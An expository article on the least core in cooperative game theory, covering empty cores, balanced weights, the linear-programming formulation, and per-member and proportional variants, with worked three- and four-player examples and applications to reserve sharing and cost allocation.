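# Least-core allocation: dividing cooperative gains when no division is stable

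## Cooperative games, the core, and why a stable split may not exist

The least core is a way to divide what a group earns by cooperating when no division is stable. It comes from cooperative game theory, which studies how players should share their earnings, given what each set of players can earn together. A division is stable if no subgroup could do better by leaving, and the set of stable divisions is called the core. Sometimes the core is empty, and the least core then consists of the divisions that make the largest gain from leaving as small as possible.

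*Cooperative Games* (Serrano, 2007) traces the core to the economist Francis Edgeworth, who in 1881 described the stable outcomes of an exchange economy as "final settlements", and to Donald Gillies, who brought the idea into game theory in 1959.

### Games, allocations and excess

A cooperative game consists of a finite set N of n players and a worth v(S) for every coalition S. A coalition is any group of players, from a single player up to N itself, the grand coalition. A coalition's worth is the money its members can secure by working together without the other players. For example, if two farmers earn 2 and 3 on their separate plots and 9 if they pool the land, then v(1) = 2, v(2) = 3 and v(12) = 9, where v(12) is short for v({1, 2}).

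A single number is enough to describe each coalition only under two assumptions, which Serrano sets out. First, players can transfer money one to one, so the members of a coalition S can split its worth, v(S), however they like. Second, players outside S cannot prevent it from getting v(S). The second assumption would fail if, for example, the firms in a cartel could start a price war against any members that quit.

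An allocation assigns a payment x_i to each player i so that the payments add up to v(N). We write x(S) for the total paid to the members of S. For the farmers, (4, 5) and (8, 1) are allocations, but (4, 4) is not, because it adds up to 8 instead of 9. An allocation is individually rational if every player gets at least what that player could earn alone, so that x_i ≥ v(i). The split (8, 1) is not individually rational, because the second farmer gets 1 but could earn 3 alone.

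The excess of a coalition S is v(S) − x(S), the total its members would gain by leaving. At (8, 1), the second farmer's excess is 3 − 1 = 2. The first farmer's excess is 2 − 8 = −6, so the first farmer would lose 6 by leaving. The survey *Cooperative games with uncertainty* (2026) treats the excess as a measure of a coalition's dissatisfaction with its share.

An allocation lies in the core if no coalition has a positive excess. For the farmers, the core contains every split that gives the first farmer between 2 and 6, including (2, 7) and (6, 3). With two players, the core requires only individual rationality, so it contains at least one split whenever pooling increases the total. With three players, the core can be empty even when pooling increases the total.

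### Three players and 12 to divide

Suppose that three players earn 12 together and nothing alone, and that the pairs earn v(12) = 10, v(13) = 9 and v(23) = 8. All three together earn more than any pair, so they gain by cooperating. If they split the 12 equally, players 1 and 2 receive 8 between them but could earn 10 by themselves. If those two receive 5 each instead, player 3 gets 2, and players 1 and 3 then receive 7 between them but could earn 9.

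More attempts will not help. A core allocation would have to satisfy

x_1 + x_2 ≥ 10, x_1 + x_3 ≥ 9, x_2 + x_3 ≥ 8.

Each player appears in two of the three conditions, so the left sides add up to twice the total payment, or 24. The right sides add up to 27, so no allocation can meet all three conditions, although each can easily be met on its own. The players would need a total of at least 13.5 to satisfy every pair, and with exactly 13.5 the only split that works is (5.5, 4.5, 3.5).

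Serrano gives a starker example, a majority vote among three players in which any two can take a prize of 1. No division of the prize is stable, because the two players who receive the least always get less than 1 between them and could take the whole prize instead.

### Balanced weights and the Bondareva–Shapley theorem

Adding up the three pair conditions counted every player twice. Multiply each condition by one half first and every player counts once: the pairs then require 5 + 4.5 + 4 = 13.5, against an available 12. The same trick works for any number of players and for coalitions of mixed sizes. Attach a weight λ_S ≥ 0 to each coalition so that, for every player, the weights on the coalitions containing that player sum to 1. Weights of this kind are balanced, and a game is balanced if

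Σ λ_S v(S) ≤ v(N)

for every choice of balanced weights. Olga Bondareva, in 1963, and Lloyd Shapley, in 1967, proved that a game has a non-empty core if and only if it is balanced.

The weights can be read as shares of time. Each player divides one unit of time among coalitions, and λ_S is the share that every member of S spends in S. A coalition that operates for a third of the time earns a third of its worth. In *On Market Games*, Shapley and Shubik (1968) describe a player as devoting a fraction of "himself" to each coalition, an idea they credit to correspondence with David Cantor and Michael Maschler in 1962. A game is then balanced when no schedule of part-time coalitions would earn more than the grand coalition. In the three-player game, players who spent half their time with each partner would earn 13.5 in total.

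One half of the theorem is easy to prove. If x is in the core, then x(S) ≥ v(S) for every S. When we multiply these inequalities by the weights and add them up, the left side is x(N) = v(N), because each player's payment has a total weight of 1. So if any timetable is worth more than v(N), the core is empty. The other half says that such a timetable always exists when the core is empty, and its proof uses linear programming. The lecture notes *Cooperative Games* set up the problem of finding the smallest total payment that gives every coalition at least its worth. The dual problem is to find the most valuable timetable, and the two problems have the same optimal value. If the best timetable is worth no more than v(N), then v(N) is enough to give every coalition at least its worth, so the core is not empty.

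There are infinitely many possible sets of weights, but only the minimal balanced collections need to be checked. These are families of coalitions that have balanced weights but would lose them if any coalition were removed. Shapley (1972), in *On Balanced Games Without Side Payments*, notes that such a collection has at most n members and only one set of weights. A four-player example, which also appears in the paper with Shubik, is {12, 13, 14, 234} with weights 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 and 2/3. The theorem extends to infinitely many players if the worths have a lower bound. Cornet and Pintér (2026), in *On the Nonemptiness of the Core*, derive that version from a theorem about asset prices and give a balanced game without such a bound whose core is empty.

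Time-sharing also helps explain why some cores are empty. In the lecture notes, an expedition finds treasure, and each piece takes two people to carry home. Three people can carry only one piece, leaving one person idle. If each pair could work half the time, the three would bring home one and a half pieces, but a half-carried piece is worth nothing. For any odd number n ≥ 3 of people, time-sharing would yield n/2 pieces, but the expedition can bring back only (n − 1)/2, so the core is empty. With an even number, no one is idle, and giving each person the value of half a piece is stable.

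Shapley and Shubik proved that a market always has a core if its goods are perfectly divisible and its traders have continuous, concave utility functions and can settle up in money. The whole market can do at least as well as any timetable by giving each trader the average of the bundles they would have received in the various coalitions, weighted by the time spent in each. Because utility is concave, the average bundle gives a trader at least as much utility as the separate bundles would give on average. The core can be empty only if something prevents this averaging, such as a treasure that comes in whole pieces or a prize that goes to any majority.

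### A four-player game

The following four-player game is small enough to check by hand. The last two columns give each coalition's payoff and excess if the players split the total equally.

| Coalition | Worth | Paid at (3, 3, 3, 3) | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any single player | 0 | 3 | −3 |
| {1, 3} | 8 | 6 | 2 |
| {3, 4} | 10 | 6 | 4 |
| Any other pair | 0 | 6 | −6 |
| {1, 2, 3}, {1, 2, 4} or {2, 3, 4} | 10 | 9 | 1 |
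| {1, 3, 4} | 11 | 9 | 2 |
| All four | 12 | 12 | 0 |

Players 3 and 4 can together earn 10 of the possible 12 without the others, but an equal split gives them a total of only 6. Giving them 10 would not make the split stable either, because players 1 and 2 would then have 2 between them, and they could earn 10 by joining with either player 3 or player 4.

The coalitions {1, 2, 3}, {1, 2, 4} and {3, 4} form a balanced collection when each has a weight of one half. Players 1 and 2 spend half their time in each of the two larger coalitions, player 3 splits time equally between {1, 2, 3} and {3, 4}, and player 4 does the same between {1, 2, 4} and {3, 4}, so each player's time adds up to 1. With these weights, the coalitions earn 5 + 5 + 5 = 15. That is more than the 12 the grand coalition earns, so the core is empty. Checking only Shapley's collection {12, 13, 14, 234} would not show this,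 because in this game it earns 8/3 + 20/3, or about 9.3. For the core to be nonempty, the game must pass the test for every balanced collection.

According to the survey mentioned above, convexity is a sufficient condition for a non-empty core. A game is convex if a player always adds at least as much to a larger coalition as to a smaller one inside it. This game is not convex, because player 4 adds 10 by joining player 3, but only 3 by joining players 1 and 3, and 2 by joining the other three.

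### Marginal contributions and equal shares

A player's marginal contribution is v(N) minus the worth of all the other players together, which is what the group loses if that player leaves. In the four-player game, player 1 contributes 12 − 10 = 2, player 2 contributes 12 − 11 = 1, and players 3 and 4 contribute 2 each, so the vector is (2, 1, 2, 2). Equal shares give each player v(N)/n, so the vector here is (3, 3, 3, 3).

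No core allocation can pay a player more than that player's marginal contribution. *Enabling inter-area reserve exchange through stable benefit allocation mechanisms* (Karaca, Delikaraoglou and colleagues, 2019) gives a short proof. The payments add up to v(N), and the players other than i must receive at least what they could earn without i, so i can receive at most v(N) minus that amount. If a player is paid more than the group would lose without them, the others can leave that player behind and share the difference. Equal shares pay player 2 an amount of 3 when player 2 adds only 1, so the other three players could gain 2 in total by breaking away together.

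These caps give a second proof that the four-player game has no core. They add up to 7, but the players have 12 to distribute. If every player received the maximum, 5 would be left over, and giving any of it to one player would make the other three better off leaving. The three-player game also has no core, since its caps of 4, 3 and 2 add up to only 9 of the 12 available. A game whose caps add up to v(N) or more may still have no core, because the caps reflect only the coalitions that leave out one player.

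Karaca and colleagues study neighbouring electricity areas that save money by sharing reserve capacity. In their first example, three areas together save an expected €4,633.1, and areas 1 and 2 save €4,460.5 without area 3, so area 3 can receive at most €172.6 in the core. Area 2 lies between the others, and no exchange can take place without it, so its marginal contribution is the entire saving. An indispensable player ensures that the core is non-empty, because if that player receives everything, the others cannot gain by leaving. The core stayed non-empty when the researchers linked areas 1 and 3 directly, but became empty when they also changed the wind scenarios and made more generators flexible. Under every division, some coalition could then gain at least €924.9 by leaving.

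### Two choices behind the word "criterion"

When the core is empty, a group that wants to stay together has to accept that some coalition could gain by leaving. It also has two separate decisions to make about how to divide the money, and "criterion" can refer to either. Karaca and colleagues use it for a reference allocation, a payment vector that a regulator might think fair and that is used to choose among equally stable divisions. Their two examples are marginal contributions and equal shares. A reference allocation need not be stable or even add up to the right total. For example, the marginal contributions (2, 1, 2, 2) do not add up to the right total.

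The other decision is how to measure a coalition's gain from leaving. It comes first because it determines which divisions count as equally stable. At equal shares in the four-player game, {1, 3} and {1, 3, 4} each have an excess of 2, so they have the same reason to leave if gains are measured in total. Per member, the pair gains 1 and the trio two thirds, so the pair has the stronger reason. *TU-games with utilities* (2024) treats the measure as a free choice and applies a utility function to each coalition's excess before comparing coalitions; dividing by the number of members is one special case. Dividing by a positive number doesn't change the sign of an excess, so the per-member measure leaves the core unchanged, but it can change which allocation comes closest to stability when the core is empty. Either measure can be used whether the reference is equal shares or marginal contributions.

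The least core measures total gains, and *A Cooperative Game Theoretic Model for Sustainable, Smallholder Carbon Farming* (2026) presents it as the closest possible approximation to the core. *Algorithmic Solutions for Maximizing Shareable Costs* (2023) reviews alternatives, including per-member and proportional measures and the cost of stability, which is the smallest outside subsidy that would let every coalition receive its worth. To choose within the least core, Karaca and colleagues favour closeness to a reference allocation, while the nucleolus uses no reference and instead minimizes the second-largest excess, then the third, and so on. The Shapley value gives each player their average contribution over all orders of joining, whether or not the result is stable.

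## The least core: minimising the largest total gain from leaving

When the core is empty, a coalition that could gain by leaving may still stay, because leaving has costs. Its members have to find each other, agree on terms and perhaps pay lawyers. A coalition that could gain 1 by leaving will stay if leaving costs 2. The least core consists of the allocations for which the smallest cost of leaving is enough to keep every coalition from breaking away.

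### A fixed cost of leaving

Suppose that any coalition other than N has to pay a fixed amount ε to break away, whatever its size. Coalition S can then secure only v(S) − ε, and no coalition gains by leaving if

x(S) ≥ v(S) − ε for every coalition S other than N.

The allocations that meet these conditions form the strong ε-core, which is the ordinary core when ε = 0. In the weak ε-core, the cost of leaving grows with the number of members in the coalition. In the four-player game, equal shares leave {3, 4} with an excess of 4, the largest of any coalition, so the equal split is in the strong ε-core only if ε is at least 4.

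Karaca and colleagues trace the definition to Shapley and Shubik's *Quasi-Cores in a Monetary Economy with Nonconvex Preferences* (1966). Markets with divisible goods and concave utility always have a core. Shapley and Shubik show that even without concave utility, an economy with enough traders has an outcome that no coalition can profitably upset.

The treasure expedition illustrates why a large group needs only a small leaving cost relative to its total gains. When the number of people n is odd, an equal split gives each person (n − 1)/(2n) of a piece. The coalition with the most to gain from leaving is everyone but one, because they can carry the whole haul and keep the share of the person they leave behind. That share is a third of a piece for three people and just under half a piece for 101. A leaving cost of half a piece is therefore enough for an expedition of any size, even one of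 101 people, who bring home 50 pieces.

An earlier memorandum, *Concepts and Theories of Pure Competition* (Shapley and Shubik, 1963), also remarks that people may spend a great deal of time and money creating a set of coalitions but need little effort to maintain them afterwards. A one-off charge for leaving fits that description.

As ε falls, the conditions tighten and the strong ε-core shrinks. The least-core value, ε*, is the smallest ε for which the strong ε-core is non-empty, and the least core is the strong ε-core at ε*. *On extensions of the core and the anticore of transferable utility games* describes it equivalently as the intersection of all the non-empty ε-cores. The name comes from Maschler, Peleg and Shapley's *Geometric Properties of the Kernel, Nucleolus, and Related Solution Concepts* (1977), which appeared in a journal in 1979.

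The best argument for choosing from the least core is that nobody needs to know what leaving costs. Suppose it costs every coalition the same amount, c. If c is at least ε*, every least-core allocation is stable, and if c is below ε*, no allocation is stable. A division outside the least core can therefore be unstable when a least-core allocation would be stable, but never the reverse.

Schulz and Uhan (2013), in *Approximating the Least Core Value and Least Core of Cooperative Games*, offer other interpretations for groups that share costs. In one, the excess measures a coalition's dissatisfaction, so least-core allocations are the "least objectionable". In another, ε* is the smallest penalty an outside authority could impose on coalitions that act alone and still keep everyone together. In their example, several firms could process their jobs on one polluting machine, but each finds it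 cheaper to open its own. An authority that finds it hard to price the pollution can still ask how much it must charge for each additional machine to get all the firms to share one.

### The linear program and its dual

To find the least core, choose the payments x_i and the number ε together:

minimise ε
subject to x(N) = v(N),
and x(S) + ε ≥ v(S) for every coalition S other than N.

This is a linear program, and it always has a solution. Any allocation satisfies every condition once ε is large enough. Nor can ε fall without limit, because the conditions for single players, x_i + ε ≥ v(i), add up to

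v(N) + nε ≥ Σ v(i), so that ε ≥ (Σ v(i) − v(N)) / n.

Schulz and Uhan use the cost version of this bound to show that every game with finite worths has a least core, even when its core is empty.

The bound is usually a weak one. In the four-player game it only says that ε is at least −3. Balanced weights, the part-time schedules behind the Bondareva–Shapley theorem, give better ones. Take balanced weights λ_S on coalitions other than N, multiply each condition by its weight and add. Every player's payment counts once, as before, while ε now counts Σλ_S times:

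v(N) + ε Σλ_S ≥ Σλ_S v(S).

Each timetable thus puts a floor under ε. By linear-programming duality, the highest floor is ε* itself:

ε* = max (Σλ_S v(S) − v(N)) / Σλ_S,

where the maximum runs over all balanced weights on coalitions other than N.

The formal dual has a variable μ_S ≥ 0 for each coalition S and a variable π for the equation x(N) = v(N), and it maximises Σμ_S v(S) − π v(N). The μ_S must add up to 1, and for each player, the μ_S of the coalitions containing that player must add up to π. Setting λ_S = μ_S/π gives balanced weights that add up to 1/π, and substituting them into the objective gives the fraction above.

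The numerator is what the coalitions would earn under the timetable beyond v(N). The denominator is the average number of coalitions working at any moment, and each coalition owes the charge in proportion to the time it works. So ε* is the charge that exactly cancels the advantage of the best timetable. As with the core, only the minimal balanced collections need checking, because the fraction always reaches its maximum at one of them.

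When the core is non-empty, no timetable earns more than v(N), so ε* is zero or negative. If it is negative, every coalition would lose at least |ε*| by leaving. The two farmers earn 2 and 3 apart and 9 together, so ε* = (5 − 9)/2 = −2. The least core is the single split (4, 5), which gives each farmer 2 more than working alone. *Least cores in energy community games* (2025) uses the least core this way, as the set of allocations with the widest margin between what coalitions receive and what they are worth.

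In a family of games from the 1963 memorandum, ε* changes sign as the worth of a pair changes. Three players earn 3 together and nothing alone, and every pair has the same worth. If that worth is 3, the core is empty and ε* = 1. If it is 2, the core is the single point (1, 1, 1) and ε* = 0, so the division is stable, but each pair receives only what it could earn on its own. If it is 1, the core is a large hexagon, ε* = −1, and the least core is the hexagon's centre, again (1, 1, 1).

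### The two games solved

In the three-player game, the players earn 12 together and the pairs earn 10, 9 and 8. Only five minimal balanced collections need checking.

| Collection | Weight of each coalition | Timetable earns | Floor under ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| {1}, {2}, {3} | 1 | 0 | −4 |
| {1}, {2, 3} | 1 | 8 | −2 |
| {2}, {1, 3} | 1 | 9 | −1.5 |
| {3}, {1, 2} | 1 | 10 | −1 |
| {1, 2}, {1, 3}, {2, 3} | 1/2 | 13.5 | 1 |

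The highest floor is 1, so ε* = 1. The pairs must then receive at least 9, 8 and 7. These amounts add up to 24, which is twice the 12 available, so no pair can receive more than its minimum. Players 1 and 2 together get 9, which leaves 3 for player 3. Similarly, player 2 gets 12 − 8 = 4 and player 1 gets 12 − 7 = 5. The least core is the single allocation (5, 4, 3), and each pair could gain 1 by leaving.

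For the four-player game, the collection {1, 2, 3}, {1, 2, 4}, {3, 4} with weights of one half has already shown that the core is empty. Its timetable earns 15 and its weights add up to 1.5, so ε* is at least (15 − 12)/1.5 = 2. To show that 2 is enough, set ε = 2 and work through the conditions:

1. {1, 2, 3} must get at least 10 − 2 = 8, so player 4 gets at most 4.
2. {1, 2, 4} must also get at least 8, so player 3 gets at most 4.
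3. {3, 4} must get at least 8, so players 3 and 4 get exactly 4 each. Players 1 and 2 share the remaining 4.
4. {1, 3} must get at least 8 − 2 = 6. Player 3 has 4, so player 1 gets at least 2.
5. {2, 3, 4} must get at least 8. Players 3 and 4 already have that much, so player 2 gets at least 0 and player 1 at most 4.

The condition for {1, 3, 4} only requires player 1 to get at least 1, and the other coalitions are worth nothing. So ε* = 2, and the least core is the segment of allocations (t, 4 − t, 4, 4) with t from 2 to 4. The excesses along this segment are as follows.

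| Coalition | Excess at (t, 4 − t, 4, 4) |
|---|---|
| {1, 2, 3}, {1, 2, 4} and {3, 4} | 2 |
| {1, 3} | 4 − t |
| {2, 3, 4} | t − 2 |
| {1, 3, 4} | 3 − t |
| All others | zero or less |

The least core reduces the largest excess from 4 under equal shares to 2, and gives players 3 and 4 a total of 8 instead of 6. Players 1 and 2 share the other 4, and the least core allows any split from 2 each to all 4 for player 1.

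### When the least core is a single point

The three-player game left no such choice because its least core is a single point. The same is true of every monotone three-player game in which single players earn nothing and the core is empty. A game is monotone if adding a member never lowers a coalition's worth.

To prove this, add the conditions for the three pairs. Each player appears in two of them, so

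2v(N) + 3ε ≥ v(12) + v(13) + v(23).

Let ε₁ be the value of ε that makes the two sides equal. No smaller ε will do. At ε₁ itself none of the three conditions can have any slack, so each pair gets exactly its worth minus ε₁, and the third player gets the rest. Player 3, for example, gets

x_3 = v(N) − v(12) + ε₁,

which is player 3's marginal contribution plus ε₁. The other two payments have the same form, so only one allocation can satisfy the pairs.

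Each single player must also get at least −ε₁. Single players are worth nothing, and v(N) is at least as large as the worth of any pair, so the four collections that include a single player each have a total worth of at most v(N). If the core is empty, the three pairs must therefore be the cause, which makes ε₁ positive. Marginal contributions are not negative in a monotone game, so every payment is also positive. The single players' conditions hold, so ε* = ε₁.

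In the example, the marginal contributions of 4, 3 and 2 each rise by 1 to give (5, 4, 3). The lecture notes *Cooperative Games* describe another case, in which three hospitals save $6 million by buying one large X-ray machine together and any two save $5 million by buying a smaller one. ε* is $1 million, and each hospital saves $2 million. In the version of Karaca and colleagues' three-area electricity example where the core is empty, the areas would also receive the same amounts whether a regulator chose marginal contributions, equal shares or anything else as the reference allocation.

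The proof relies on the core being empty. Suppose players 1 and 2 can earn 6 together, player 3 adds nothing, and no one earns anything alone. Then ε* = 0, and every split of the 6 between players 1 and 2 is in the least core, from (6, 0, 0) to (0, 6, 0).

With more players, the size of the least core depends on the balanced collection that determines ε*. Every coalition in that collection must receive exactly its worth minus ε*, because any slack would let ε fall. If the collection is minimal and has k members, this gives k independent equations for the n payments, so the least core has at most n − k dimensions. A balanced collection without N has at least two members, so the dimension is at most n − 2.

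A tighter limit applies when the core is empty and the grand coalition earns at least as much as any two groups into which it might split. The only balanced collections with two members are such splits, and none of them can produce a positive ε*, so k is at least 3 and the dimension is at most n − 3. The least core is therefore a point for three players and at most a segment for four, so the segment in the four-player game has the highest dimension possible under these conditions. Without the condition on splits, the least core can have a higher dimension. For example, if {1, 2} and {3, 4} each earned 10 on their own, all four players earned 12 together, every trio earned 10 and all other coalitions earned nothing, each of the two pairs would get 6 and could divide it in any way, so the least core would be a square.

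### Which guarantees survive

Every core allocation is individually rational and gives nothing to a player who adds nothing. The least core relaxes the conditions for all coalitions, including single players, so neither guarantee carries over automatically.

Karaca and colleagues prove that when the core is empty, the least core still gives exactly zero to a player d who adds nothing to any coalition. Suppose d received a positive payment. Adding d to a coalition would then raise its total payment but not its worth, so every coalition containing d would have an excess below the largest one. Moving a small enough amount from d evenly to the other players would lower the excess of every coalition without d and keep the excess of every coalition with d below the old maximum. The largest excess would therefore fall, which is impossible because the least core already minimises it. A similar argument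 shows that d cannot get a negative payment.

The core gives nothing to a player whose marginal contribution to N is zero, even if that player is useful in smaller coalitions. The least core can give such a player a positive share. For example, when any two of three players can take a prize of 1, the total stays the same if any one player leaves, but the least core gives each player a third. This seems reasonable, since each can be half of a winning pair.

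In monotone games whose single players earn nothing, least-core allocations are individually rational, so no player gets less than 0. Karaca and colleagues adapt the proof from Maschler, Peleg and Shapley, which is similar to the one above. If player i had a negative payment, any coalition without i would get more than the same coalition with i added, and its worth would be no higher. All coalitions without i would therefore have slack, and their members could each give i a little, which would again reduce the largest excess. This is why player 2 in the four-player game can get 0 at the end of the segment but never less, even though the condition for player 2 alone would allow −2. The lecture notes add x_i ≥ 0 to the linear program, which doesn't change the solutions for monotone games.

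If a larger group can earn less than a smaller one, the guarantee fails. Suppose players 1 and 2 earn 6 together, but all three earn nothing because player 3 gets in the way, and no other coalition earns anything. Then ε* = 3, and player 3 must pay the other two a total of 3, even though it could leave and lose nothing. Ruling out negative payments would raise the largest excess to 6. Karaca and colleagues meet this problem when they divide the savings after the weather is known, because cooperation can raise costs on a particular day. They solve it by fixing each area's percentage share in advance from the expected savings, so that an area may lose money on some days but not on average.

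Two interchangeable players can receive different amounts, as in the split (6, 0, 0), although every least core also contains an allocation that treats them alike. Yanovskaya, in *Consistent Subsolutions of the Least Core*, lists other properties that the least core has, including that renaming the players makes no difference, and one that it lacks, consistency. For example, suppose the four-player game is settled at (2, 2, 4, 4), and players 3 and 4 accept their 4 each but remain available for hire at that price. Player 1 could hire player 3 and keep 8 − 4 = 4. Player 2 could hire both and keep 10 − 8 = 2. Players 1 and 2 have 4 to divide, and the least core of their two-player game is (3, 1), which gives each of them 1 less than they could keep by hiring. If the group applied the least core again, it would therefore reject the (2, 2) it had first accepted.

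### Two members or twenty

The main objection to the least core is that it doesn't adjust for the size of coalitions. Split equally, a total gain of 2 gives 1 to each member of a pair but only 0.1 to each member of a group of twenty, yet the least core treats both coalitions as having the same incentive to leave.

One workshop has two people and earns 10, and another has twenty people and earns 50. Neither can operate with anyone missing. An authority wants them to share a machine to reduce pollution, but they would get in each other's way and earn only 56 in total. The least-core value is (60 − 56)/2 = 2, so the small workshop gets 8 and the large one gets 48. On average, people in the small workshop lose 1 each, ten times as much as people in the large one. If all 22 people shared the loss of 4 equally, each would lose about 0.18.

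The even spread may not keep the workshops together, though it looks fairer. It leaves the large workshop 3.64 short, so if a second machine carries a flat charge of 2, that workshop can pay the charge, have 1.64 left to share, and will leave. At the least-core split, neither workshop gains by leaving after paying the charge. When members can transfer money freely and the obstacle to leaving is a single bill, the total gain is the right measure, regardless of how many people share it.

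Many obstacles to leaving grow with the size of the coalition, however. Shapley and Shubik mention the cost of communication and the lack of time to talk to everyone as reasons why people in large markets accept prices instead of bargaining. If each person who joins a breakaway has to be found and persuaded, twenty people need a larger total gain than two, and a flat charge overstates the threat from large coalitions. Size is also an imperfect guide, because by the same memorandum's reasoning, twenty people who already belong to a union may find it easier to leave together than two strangers would.

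The objection is stronger against reading excess as dissatisfaction. A whole group can be charged for leaving, but its individual members are the ones unhappy with their pay, and someone who is 0.1 short has less to complain about than someone who is 1 short. Anyone who defends the least core as the least objectionable division therefore needs a reason to add up complaints across people before comparing them. Someone who treats ε as a charge needs only evidence that the cost of leaving is about the same for small and large coalitions.

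The dispute makes no difference in the three-player game, because the coalitions that determine the answer are all pairs. It does matter in the four-player game, where the pair {3, 4} has the same excess in the least core as the trios {1, 2, 3} and {1, 2, 4}, so measuring the gain per member would shift money towards players 3 and 4.

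## Other ways to measure a deviation: per member, in proportion, or by equal division

Size is not the only thing that the least core leaves out. A gain of 2 also counts the same for a coalition worth 10 as for one worth 1,000. Solymosi (2019), in *Weighted nucleoli and dually essential coalitions (extended version)*, makes both criticisms of the plain excess and puts the main alternatives into one scheme. Give every coalition other than N a positive weight q(S), and let its members fall short of its worth by that weight times a common rate ε:

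x(S) ≥ v(S) − q(S)ε for every coalition S other than N.

The allocations that meet these conditions at the smallest possible ε form a weighted least core. A weight of 1 for every coalition gives the ordinary least core. The per-member version uses the number of members, |S|, and the proportional version uses the worth, v(S). The argument with part-time schedules works as before. Multiply each condition by its balanced weight, add them up, and the smallest rate is

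max (Σλ_S v(S) − v(N)) / Σλ_S q(S).

Only the denominator depends on the measure. Solymosi also gives a test for a proposed allocation, which belongs to a weighted least core exactly when the coalitions with the largest weighted excess include a balanced collection.

### Per member

People decide whether to walk out by looking at their own pay. If a breakaway group splits its gain equally, each member gains

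(v(S) − x(S)) / |S|,

which is an equal share of the coalition's worth minus the average pay of its members. The weak ε-core, in which the cost of leaving grows with the number of leavers, leads to the same measure.

With q(S) = |S|, the denominator adds up the time that all the players spend in coalitions. Each player has one unit of time, so the sum is always n, and the per-member least-core value is

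δ* = max (Σλ_S v(S) − v(N)) / n.

Because the denominator is the same for every schedule, the most valuable schedule determines δ*. In the four-player game, a schedule earns 15 if it gives {1, 2, 3}, {1, 2, 4} and {3, 4} half the time each. No schedule can earn more, because payments of (3, 2, 5, 5), which total 15, would give every coalition at least its worth. So δ* = (15 − 12)/4 = 0.75.

The three coalitions in the schedule must receive exactly their worth minus 0.75 per member. The pair {3, 4} gets 10 − 1.5 = 8.5, and the trios {1, 2, 3} and {1, 2, 4} get 10 − 2.25 = 7.75 each. Each trio leaves 4.25 for the player outside it, so players 3 and 4 get 4.25 each, and players 1 and 2 share the other 3.5. The pair {1, 3} must get at least 8 − 1.5 = 6.5, so player 1 gets at least 2.25. Player 2 must get at least −0.75, so player 1 gets at most 4.25. The per-member least core is therefore (t,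 3.5 − t, 4.25, 4.25) with t from 2.25 to 4.25.

Players 3 and 4 do better here than in the least core, where they get 4 each. There, their pair and the two trios could each gain 2 by leaving, which is 1 per member for the pair but only two thirds per member for a trio. To even this out, players 1 and 2 give up 0.5 between them, and players 3 and 4 receive 0.25 more each. The pair's total gain from leaving then falls to 1.5 and each trio's rises to 2.25, or 0.75 per member in each coalition. In general, measuring the gain per member instead of in total favors small coalitions over large ones.

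When the core is empty, ε* is at most (n − 1)δ*, because a coalition other than N has at most n − 1 members, each charged δ*. Meir (2014), in *Mechanisms for Stability and Welfare*, adds a lower limit of √n times δ* for games in which two separate groups never earn less by merging. The four-player game is one of these, and its ε* of 2 lies between the limits of 1.5 and 2.25. Meir also notes that nδ*, which is 3 here, is the smallest outside subsidy that would satisfy every coalition.

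The per-member measure has a drawback that the least core avoids in this game. At t = 4.25, player 2 gets −0.75 and would have to pay to take part in a venture that player 2 could leave at no loss. Young, Okada and Hashimoto (1982), in *Cost Allocation in Water Resources Development*, mention the remedy of requiring that no player get less than they could earn alone. With that requirement, t can be no higher than 3.5, and δ* is still 0.75.

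They also credit the economist Reinhard Selten with noticing that the measure can involve players who add nothing to any coalition. Take three players, any two of whom can win a prize of 1, and add a fourth who contributes nothing. The best schedule earns 1.5, so δ* = 0.5/4 = 0.125. The first three players get 0.375 each, and the fourth must pay 0.125. Whenever the core is empty, a player who adds nothing pays δ*. This is because, if x is in the per-member least core, the payments x_i + δ* have the smallest total that would satisfy every coalition, and payments with the smallest total give such a player nothing. The least core gives such a player zero, which is a point in favour of the total measure.

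### In proportion

A shortfall of 2 means more to a coalition that could earn 4 than to one that could earn 400. The proportional measure asks every coalition to accept the same percentage cut. If that cut is τ, the conditions are

x(S) ≥ (1 − τ)v(S) for every coalition S other than N.

Suppose no worth is negative and at least one is positive. Adding up the conditions with balanced weights shows that (1 − τ) times the value of any schedule can be at most v(N), so the smallest cut is

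τ* = 1 − v(N) / max Σλ_S v(S).

The same schedule decides τ* and δ*, since both rise with its value. In the four-player game, τ* = 1 − 12/15, or 20%.

Young and colleagues prove a result that makes both measures easy to compute. The calculation starts from the payments with the smallest total that would give every coalition at least its worth, ignoring how much the group has to divide. In the four-player game, these payments have the form (s, 5 − s, 5, 5), with s from 3 to 5, and add up to 15, which is 3 more than the group has. Subtracting 0.75 from each player's payment gives the per-member least core. Cutting every payment by 20% gives the proportional least core, (t, 4 − t, 4, 4) with t from 2.4 to 4.

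Players 3 and 4 get the same under the proportional measure as in the least core, because the three coalitions that determine the answer are each worth 10, and 20% of 10 is 2. But {1, 3} is worth 8, so it may fall only 1.6 short instead of 2, and player 1 must get at least 2.4 instead of 2.

In the three-player game, where the pairs are worth 10, 9 and 8, measuring gains in total or per member gives the same division, (5, 4, 3), but measuring them in proportion gives a different one. Payments of (5.5, 4.5, 3.5) would satisfy everyone but add up to 13.5, and scaling them down to the available 12 gives about (4.89, 4, 3.11). Player 1, who belongs to the two most valuable pairs, gives up about 0.11 to player 3.

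The proportional measure has trouble with coalitions that are worth little or nothing. Young and colleagues describe three towns, with B between A and C, that could build a joint waterworks. A and B would save $0.4 million a year by building together, as would B and C, while A and C would save nothing without B. All three together would save $1.6 million. The core is not empty, so the measures determine how large a margin each coalition gets above its worth. The least core gives each town $0.533 million. The per-member least core gives B $0.8 million and the other two $0.4 million each. The proportional least core gives B the whole $1.6 million. Any multiple of zero is zero, so this measure guarantees A and C no margin without B, and both pairs that include B can get four times what they could save only if B gets everything.

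Under the proportional least core, the division of gains also depends on what the players count as part of a coalition's worth. Suppose that player 3 in the three-player game has a salary of 10, and that the worth of every coalition containing player 3 now includes it. The salary doesn't change who can gain by leaving. The least core and the per-member least core both add 10 to player 3's payment and leave the other payments unchanged. The proportional least core pays player 3 about 12.64, which is 2.64 on top of the salary, down from 3.11 before. Players 1 and 2 receive the difference, although they have nothing to do with the salary.

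*Extensions of solution concepts by means of multiplicative ε-tax games* (1986) proposes avoiding this problem by applying the percentage only to what a coalition earns beyond the sum of its members' separate worths. The salary then cancels out, because player 3 receives it whether or not they join the coalition. The change would not help A and C, because the towns' savings are already net of what each would pay alone.

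A percentage does have the advantage of being comparable across games of different sizes. In *On some approximately balanced combinatorial cooperative games*, Faigle and Kern study groups that share the cost of a round trip through all their locations. When the locations are random points in the plane, a charge of about 6% on breakaway coalitions is enough, with high probability, to make some division stable. An absolute charge would be hard to interpret without knowing the length of the trip.

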